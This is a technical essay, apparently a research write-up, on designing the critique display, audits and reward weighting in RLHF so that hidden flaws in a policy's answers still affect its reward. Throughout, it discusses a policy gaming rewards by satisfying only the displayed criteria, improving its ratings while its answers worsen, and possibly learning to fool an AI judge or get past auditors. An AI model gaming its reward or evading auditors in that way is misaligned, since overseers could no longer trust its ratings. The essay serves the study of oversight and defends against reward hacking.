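Rubric Dropout removes criteria from a complete list. The training judge already graded every criterion, and the reward without dropout counted them all, so any benefit must come from making the reward less predictable. Yang and colleagues offer a tentative explanation. Dropping half the criteria halves every answer's lead over its group on average, which GRPO's rescaling cancels out, but the noise differs between answers. A 4-point lead that rests on one criterion becomes 4 or 0, with a standard deviation of 2. If the same lead comes from four criteria worth 1 point each, the standard deviation is only 1. The model should therefore be slower to learn shortcuts that satisfy a single criterion.

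Showing raters a random selection of critiques would sometimes reveal the ones that a capped list hides. The main benefit would be that policies start to lose reward for the flaws those critiques describe. The experiment couldn't test this because its policies had no hidden criteria. It does suggest that a policy can learn from a reward that leaves out half its criteria at each step, but three critiques out of ten would be a smaller fraction than any the researchers tried.

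Rubric Dropout can also omit inverse-probability weights because all 16 answers share the same rubric and the same selection from it, so any constant factor cancels when GRPO compares them. But a critic writes a different list for each answer, often of a different length, so the factor n/k differs between answers, and omitting it leads to the averaging trap. The randomness of the selection doesn't cancel either, since one answer's worst flaw may be shown while another's stays hidden.

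A developer could recover part of this protection by selecting kinds of flaw instead of individual critiques. For one prompt, raters might see all the critiques about security and error handling for every answer, and for the next prompt, all those about correctness and documentation. The selection would be the same for every answer to a prompt, and near-duplicates would be kept or dropped together, as in Block Dropout.

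Neither approach improves the list itself. *RubricArmor* (2026) objects that Rubric Dropout leaves a rubric's defects unrepaired, and proposes fixing the rubric before training as a complementary step. For critiques, that would mean improving the critic.

### Predictable and random testing

Teachers face a related choice between telling students what will be on a test and keeping them guessing. Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, compares tests to police patrols. Drivers who know where the police are will slow down only there. If the police could be anywhere, the risk of being caught is spread over every road and may be too small to slow anyone down. Lazear concludes that the best rule depends on how difficult learning and monitoring are. Students who find learning hard need concentrated incentives, so it is better to tell them exactly what the test requires.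 A less specific standard works better for more able students.

The same trade-off applies to a policy when the ratings are unweighted. Suppose an answer can have ten kinds of flaw, each of severity 3, and a rater has time to check for three. If avoiding a kind of flaw costs the policy 1.5 points of reward, the two schemes compare as follows:

- If raters always check the same three kinds, avoiding each gains 3 points and costs 1.5. The policy avoids three kinds and neglects seven.
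- If raters check three kinds at random, each has a 30% chance, so avoiding it gains 0.9 points on average. That is less than it costs, and the policy avoids none.

If the policy loses only 0.5 points by avoiding a flaw, the random check does much better, since the policy then avoids all ten kinds of flaw, but still only three under the fixed check. Random checks therefore suit a capable policy that can avoid flaws while losing few points, and checking a fixed set of serious flaws may help a weak policy more.

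Inverse-probability weighting with a weight of 10/3 makes a flaw that raters find count for 10 points, so avoiding a flaw gains 3 points on average. The policy then avoids all ten kinds of flaw in both cases, because the larger penalty makes up for the low chance that raters find each one. The weighting has to happen after the rating, because a scale from 1 to 7 doesn't allow a 10-point deduction.

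*A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2005) studies a mixture of the two approaches. It shows that short periods of intense policing at random times can be part of the best strategy for a police force that wants to minimize crime. A developer could similarly pick one kind of flaw for each round of ratings and show every critique of it. During that round, avoiding the flaw would raise the rating by its full severity. In later rounds, the drawbacks of avoiding it would push the policy back toward the flaw, so this works only if the habit of avoiding it outlasts the round.

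### What random display costs

Selecting critiques at random makes the ratings noisier. Suppose a rater's own inconsistency has a standard deviation of 2 points. Showing a random three of the five critiques raises the variance of each rating from 4 to about 12.3, so a developer needs about three times as many ratings for an equally precise average. The mixed display, with the function's poor ranking, would need four and a half times as many. The noise is greater with longer lists. For an answer with ten flaws, two of each severity from 1 to 5, the true loss is 30 and a random three give a standard deviation of about 7.2. A reward model can reduce the number of extra ratings needed by learning from similar flaws in different answers, so the developer doesn't need several ratings of each answer.

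Raters would probably also see more false critiques, because a helpfulness score like the one Saunders and colleagues used should push them into the tail, where a cap hides them. Weighting magnifies a rater's mistakes. If a rater believes a false critique in the random place of a mixed display and deducts 2 points, the answer loses 6 after weighting. On average, the answer loses what it would have lost if the rater had read the whole list and made the same mistakes. The weights remove the bias caused by the cap but leave any bias caused by believing the critic.

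Filler critiques add noise even when raters recognize them as false. If the critic adds five of them to the five real critiques of the Python function, the average deduction stays at 15, but the standard deviation rises from 2.9 to 9.2. In one display out of twelve, the rater sees only false critiques. Filtering them out before the draw would help, but a strict filter is another cap, because any critique it removes has no chance of being shown.

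Finally, some raters won't see serious flaws that a cap would have shown. The critique that reports the Python function's crash ranks second, so a cap of three always displays it, but a random selection leaves it out 40% of the time. For a task with a right or wrong answer, where the critic usually puts the decisive flaw first, a purely random selection is clearly worse than the cap. A mixed display avoids this by always showing the top-ranked critique. The omissions average out over thousands of training ratings, but not when someone relies on a single rating to decide whether to run the code.

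## Full review of a sample and audits of the hidden critiques

A developer can also keep the cap for ordinary ratings and check a random sample more thoroughly. In a full review, a rater sees the critic's whole list of critiques for an answer and has plenty of time to rate it. In a tail audit, an auditor takes critiques that raters never saw and judges whether each one is true and how severe the flaw is.

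The Python function loses 7 points when raters see three of its five critiques, and it would lose 15 in a full review. A tail audit would check only the two hidden critiques, about the path check and the unclosed file, and would find both true, with a total severity of 8. The two checks agree here because the example's critic makes no false claims and its raters notice nothing unaided. If raters usually spot the path check themselves, the tail audit still finds 8 points, but the full review lowers the rating by only 3 more. A real critic's false claims have the opposite effect, because a rater who believes some of them will deduct too much in a full review, while an auditor who checks each claim will reject them.

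Either check can simply monitor training or can also feed into the reward. The second use needs far more reviews.

### Tracking hidden severity during training

To monitor the tail, a developer saves the policy's answers at several points in training, runs the same critic on all of them, and audits a random sample of the hidden critiques from each point. Counting a false critique as severity 0,

hidden severity per answer = hidden critiques per answer × average severity of the audited critiques

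The developer already has every list, so only the average severity requires auditors. With invented numbers, an audit might show this:

| | Early in training | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction for displayed critiques | 9 | 5 |
| Hidden critiques per answer | 5 | 6 |
| Average severity of audited critiques | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Hidden severity per answer | 4 | 9 |
| True loss | 13 | 14 |

Ratings improve by 4 points while the answers get slightly worse. If the severities have a standard deviation of 1.5 and auditors check 200 critiques each time, the estimated rise in hidden severity has a standard error of about 0.8 points. Auditors would clearly detect a rise of 5 points but not a rise of 1.

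Using the same critic throughout matters because a newer one might list more flaws and make later answers look worse than they are. But an old critic may miss flaws in a trained policy's answers, so the developer could run both critics on all the saved answers. No developer appears to have published such a series for a capped list.

### What a clean audit proves

Suppose auditors read every hidden critique for 300 randomly chosen answers and find no serious flaw. If a share q of all answers had a serious flaw in the tail, the chance of such a clean sample would be (1 − q)³⁰⁰. That chance is 5% when

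q = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

A higher rate would produce a clean sample less than 5% of the time, so the developer can be 95% confident that the rate is at most about 1%. The same calculation gives these upper limits for other samples:

| Answers audited | No serious flaw found | One found |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.47% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.16% |

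If auditors check 300 individual hidden critiques instead of all the hidden critiques for 300 answers, the 1% limit applies to critiques rather than answers. With six hidden critiques per answer, that limit still allows six serious hidden flaws per hundred answers.

A limit of 1% can also leave a large share of serious flaws in the tail when such flaws are rare. If 2% of answers contain one, half of those flaws could be in the tail.

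Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, study this kind of audit for any process in which a filter decides which items people see. They prove that labels from the selected items alone can't usefully limit how much the filter missed. The proof compares two cases in which the selected items are identical, but in one of them every excluded item is relevant. A reviewer of the selected items can't tell the cases apart, so any valid limit must allow for the worse one. For a capped list, this means that even millions of ratings of displayed critiques can't limit the harm in the undisplayed tail unless the developer assumes something about the ranking. Kovařík and Carey's limit on hidden evidence makes such an assumption, so it is only as reliable as the ranking.

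To show that fewer than m relevant items remain in an excluded pool of N, an audit that finds none must inspect a number of items roughly proportional to N/m. The same paper proves that this holds however the items are chosen. Halving m therefore roughly doubles the number of items to inspect.

The developer can save effort by skipping answers whose whole list fits within the cap, because they have no tail. If 60% of answers have a tail and an audit of 300 of those finds no problems, the limit for all answers is 0.6%. After changing the critic or the cap in response to an audit, the developer needs a fresh sample to check the new version, because the old sample influenced its design and is no longer an independent test.

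### The elusion test in legal document review

In US lawsuits, each side has to search its own files and hand over the relevant documents. The search often leaves most of the files unread, and the other side can't tell what the search missed. Lawyers read a random sample of the unread documents to estimate what share of them is relevant, which they call "elusion".

In *City of Rockford v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc* (2018), the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois ordered such a test in a dispute over the price of the drug Acthar. The court took its definition of elusion from *The Grossman-Cormack Glossary of Technology Assisted Review* (2013). Both sides had agreed on a keyword search. The drug company proposed to discuss further search terms only if the plaintiffs had reason to believe documents were missing, which is like auditing the hidden critiques only when something looks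 wrong. Magistrate Judge Iain Johnston instead required a random sample of the discarded documents, with 95% confidence and a 2% margin of error. He rejected the company's complaint about cost because it had offered no evidence for it. The company had to hand over any relevant documents in the sample, and the two sides then had to discuss whether to change the search.

That margin requires a sample of about 2,400 documents. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" in the field on the number 2,399. The 2% margin is the worst case, which occurs when half of the documents in the pile are relevant. If a sample of 2,399 contains no relevant documents, the upper limit on the share of relevant documents in the pile is about 0.12%.

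A low miss rate can still leave many relevant documents behind. In a dispute between O2COOL and Deal Genius, a court ordered elusion testing of the documents that matched none of the search terms, according to the text on FindLaw. A sample of almost 2,400 contained two relevant documents, a rate of 0.08%, according to a summary by the law firm Sidley. At that rate, the roughly 660,000 discarded documents would include about 530 relevant ones, with a 95% upper limit of roughly 1,700. A policy that writes millions of answers could likewise produce many serious hidden flaws at a rate that would seem negligible in an audit.

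The elusion test also misses reviewers' mistakes on documents they have read, and a tail audit has the same weakness. Cameron's *Gen AI TAR* describes a 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave, in which a team of 24 people reviewed 45,004 documents with software that chose what they should read. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, an article for e-discovery specialists, quotes the study's comparison of two checks. A sample of the discarded pile contained no relevant documents, so the software reported that the review had found 100% of the relevant documents in the collection. A blinded expert who examined a random sample of the whole collection put the figure at 64%. Reviewers had read the missing documents and wrongly marked them irrelevant, so the discarded pile didn't contain them.

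Douglas Forrest, who wrote the article, works for an e-discovery firm and has advised plaintiffs, who benefit from stricter checks. But he cites a 2024 study in which, in five comparisons, testing only the discarded pile made the share of relevant documents found look 16 to 36 percentage points higher than it was. eDiscovery Today's *Informal Discovery Dispute* (2025) reports that a judge in litigation over insulin prices raised concerns about a proposal to test only that pile. According to ACEDS, she required samples from the whole collection instead.

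The model for that ruling was a protocol ordered by Magistrate Judge Gilbert (2018), in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*. It draws 500 documents that reviewers had marked relevant, 500 that they had marked irrelevant and 2,000 that nobody had read. An expert then judges all 3,000 without knowing which group each came from. For critiques, the corresponding groups are displayed critiques that raters accepted, displayed critiques that they dismissed, and the tail. With invented numbers for 10,000 answers, an audit might find:

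| Group | Critiques | Audited | True and serious | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed and accepted | 18,000 | 500 | 100 | 3,600 |
| Displayed and dismissed | 12,000 | 500 | 25 | 600 |
| Hidden | 50,000 | 2,000 | 40 | 1,000 |

Raters accepted 69% of the estimated 5,200 serious flaws on the critic's lists, dismissed 12% and never saw 19%. Auditing only the hidden critiques would miss the about 600 flaws that raters dismissed, and showing raters more critiques wouldn't recover them.

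Mixing the groups also keeps auditors from expecting low-ranked critiques to be trivial. Cormack, Grossman and colleagues (2024) emphasize in *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery* that such estimates are valid only if the people judging the sample work independently of the process under test, so raters who dismissed a critique during training shouldn't audit it later.

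### The second review of "flawless" answers

In a related check in 2024, McAleese and colleagues had contractors review ChatGPT training answers rated "flawless" a second time. Contractors who read the critic's critique substantially marked down 24% of the answers it had flagged, compared with 6% in the replication without critiques. Most of the answers were not code, although the critic had trained mainly on code.

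This check covered approved answers. The first raters had worked without a critic, so no cap had hidden any critiques from them. The result therefore doesn't show how many serious critiques rank below third place.

The 24% also covers only answers that the critic flagged. If the critic had flagged 30% of the "flawless" answers, for example, contractors would have marked down about 7% of all the "flawless" answers, close to the 6% in the replication.

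A developer could adapt the method to test a cap on the critiques raters see. The developer would take answers that have hidden critiques and that received top ratings from raters with the capped list. A random half would go to a second rater along with the hidden critiques, and the other half would go to a second rater with the same capped list as before. Because the split is random, a difference between the two groups would come from the hidden critiques and not from the kind of answer.

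### Putting audits into the reward

Monitoring does not change what the policy learns. If a developer fully reviews 5% of answers and mixes these ratings in with the rest, the average penalty is only 5% of the hidden severity. In the worked model this is the same as λ = 0.05. Fixing the path check then gains 0.25 points instead of 5, and renaming the variable still loses 3.75.

To restore the full penalty on average, the developer has to multiply the hidden part of each audited deduction by 1/0.05 = 20, as in the inverse-probability weighting used for random display. The Python function then loses 7 points 95% of the time and 7 + 20 × 8 = 167 points the other 5%. The average is the correct 15, but the standard deviation is about 35, against 2.9 when raters see three critiques at random. If raters' own inconsistency has a standard deviation of 2 points, the developer needs about 300 times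 as many ratings for an average as precise as when raters see every critique. The multiplier also magnifies auditors' mistakes, so an auditor who believes one false critique and deducts 2 points lowers the answer's score by 40.

Two changes reduce this noise. The developer can fit a second reward model to the audited answers alone to predict the hidden deduction, then add its prediction to the score of every answer. The audited answers need no weight of 20 here, because they are a random sample. But 5% of 100,000 ratings is only 5,000 examples, and a flaw that occurs in 1% of answers would appear in about 50 of them, which may be too few to learn from.

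Alternatively, an AI judge can estimate the hidden severity of every answer from the full list, and the audits can correct the judge's errors. Suppose the judge estimates 7 points for the two hidden flaws in the Python function, and an audit would give 8. The deduction is 7 + 7 = 14 without an audit and 14 + 20 × (8 − 7) = 34 with one. The average is again 15, and the standard deviation is only about 4.4. The average stays correct however bad the judge is, as long as the audits are random and accurate. But if the policy learns to fool the judge, the judge's errors grow and the corrections become noisier.

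The developer should choose answers for audit only after the policy has written them, so that nothing in the prompt can signal an audit. The developer should also keep some audits out of the reward. Once the policy trains on the auditors' verdicts, it may learn to get past the auditors too, and those verdicts are no longer an independent measure.

### Cost and the choice of answers

Contractors working for McAleese and colleagues typically took about fifty minutes to write a critique. Checking an existing critique should usually be faster, but a full review, in which the rater also searches for new flaws, could take as long. At that pace, 300 full reviews would take 250 hours, which a developer could manage at several points in training. Reviewing 5% of 100,000 ratings would take more than 4,000 hours, so using audits as an incentive is practical only for high-risk tasks or with much faster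 reviews.

Spending review hours on the answers most likely to have problems is a good way to find flaws. When McAleese and colleagues gave priority to answers whose critiques had high reward-model scores, contractors were more likely to catch a problem and saw fewer invented ones. But this method favours critiques that score highly, so it repeats the original problem of neglecting the low-ranked ones. A sample chosen this way also can't show how common hidden flaws are.

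Recent work on checking AI-generated labels often combines a random sample with a targeted one. *An Empirical Study of Downstream Adaptation for Agent Skills* (2026) had people check 293 randomly chosen records and all 35 with a low-confidence label, ten of which were already in the random sample. The researchers estimated the accuracy of the remaining labels from the random records alone. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) uses the model's confidence to guide which AI labels a person should verify in text and image classification. For critiques, such a method would direct auditors to uncertain cases, but a critic can also be confidently wrong about severity.

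A targeted sample can still give an unbiased estimate if the developer knows how likely each item was to be chosen. In *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026), which examines a cybersecurity benchmark, reviewers rechecked 90 of 1,400 labels on which two rounds of AI review had agreed, and deliberately took more from suspicious categories. They found two errors, or 2.2%. Both came from a category that supplied 25 of the 90 checks but only 149 of the 1,400 labels, so the weighted rate is

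(149/1,400) × (2/25) = 0.85%

The other 65 checks found no errors. Even if they were one random sample, the error rate among the remaining labels could still be as high as 4.5%, so the estimate of 0.85% is less certain than it looks. In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026), experts agreed with the AI on all 24 randomly chosen items and on 35 of the 40 with the lowest confidence. With no errors in a random sample of 24, the error rate could still be as high as 12%.

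### Flaws that auditors miss

All these limits assume that auditors recognize a serious flaw when they read a critique of it. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari make this assumption for most of their results, but they extend one result to auditors who miss some relevant items, provided the developer knows the minimum share that auditors catch. If auditors recognize at least 80% of serious flaws, a clean sample of 300 answers gives a limit of about 1.2%, and the developer needs about 375 answers to bring the limit back to 1%. At 50%, the limit with 300 answers is 2%.

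A developer can measure that share using flaws that are already known. Contractors wrote explanations of the bugs they inserted for McAleese and colleagues, so a developer could add critiques of such bugs to the audit, without marking them, and count how many the auditors rate as serious. But planted bugs differ from the natural mistakes of a trained policy, and auditors may be better at recognizing one kind than the other.

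AI auditors would reduce the cost but may share the critic's blind spots. In *Arya Forge* (2026), which covers training data about finance, two AI agents built on the same base model separately reviewed 200 records. The researchers caution that correlated assumptions limit what the agents' judgements can prove. If a critic underrates a kind of security flaw, an auditor built on the same model may agree that the flaw is minor, and the audit will miss the problem. A developer should therefore use a different model for the audit, have people recheck a random sample of its verdicts, and not treat agreement between two copies of one model as confirmation.

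A tail audit also misses any flaw that the critic never listed. The audit in *Is This Evidence Decision-Critical?* (2026) had a similar limit. Three reviewers independently checked 400 of 6,913 generated examples without seeing the models' judgements, but they assumed the original labels were correct, so they couldn't find errors in those labels. Omissions can be the larger problem. On the random sample in *An Empirical Study of Downstream Adaptation for Agent Skills*, people added 136 labels that the AI had left out and removed only 30.

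A full review can find unlisted flaws, but seeing the list first tends to narrow the rater's search, so the rater should record flaws before reading it. One person will still miss many, since labelers in the experiment by Saunders and colleagues found only 27% of planted flaws without help.

Several independent reviews make it possible to estimate how many flaws everyone missed. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) adapts a method for estimating the size of a population to relevant documents that reviewers haven't yet found, and reports good results in simulations. Applied to critiques, the simplest version of the method counts the true flaws that exactly one reviewer found (f₁) and those that exactly two found (f₂):

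estimated unseen flaws = f₁² / (2f₂)

If five reviewers together find 20 flaws in a set of answers, 8 of them found once and 4 found twice, the estimated number of missed flaws is 8²/(2 × 4) = 8. Many flaws found only once suggest that others remain. The estimate is too low if the reviewers tend to find the same flaws, as copies of one model would, and it can't account for a kind of flaw that none of them can recognize.
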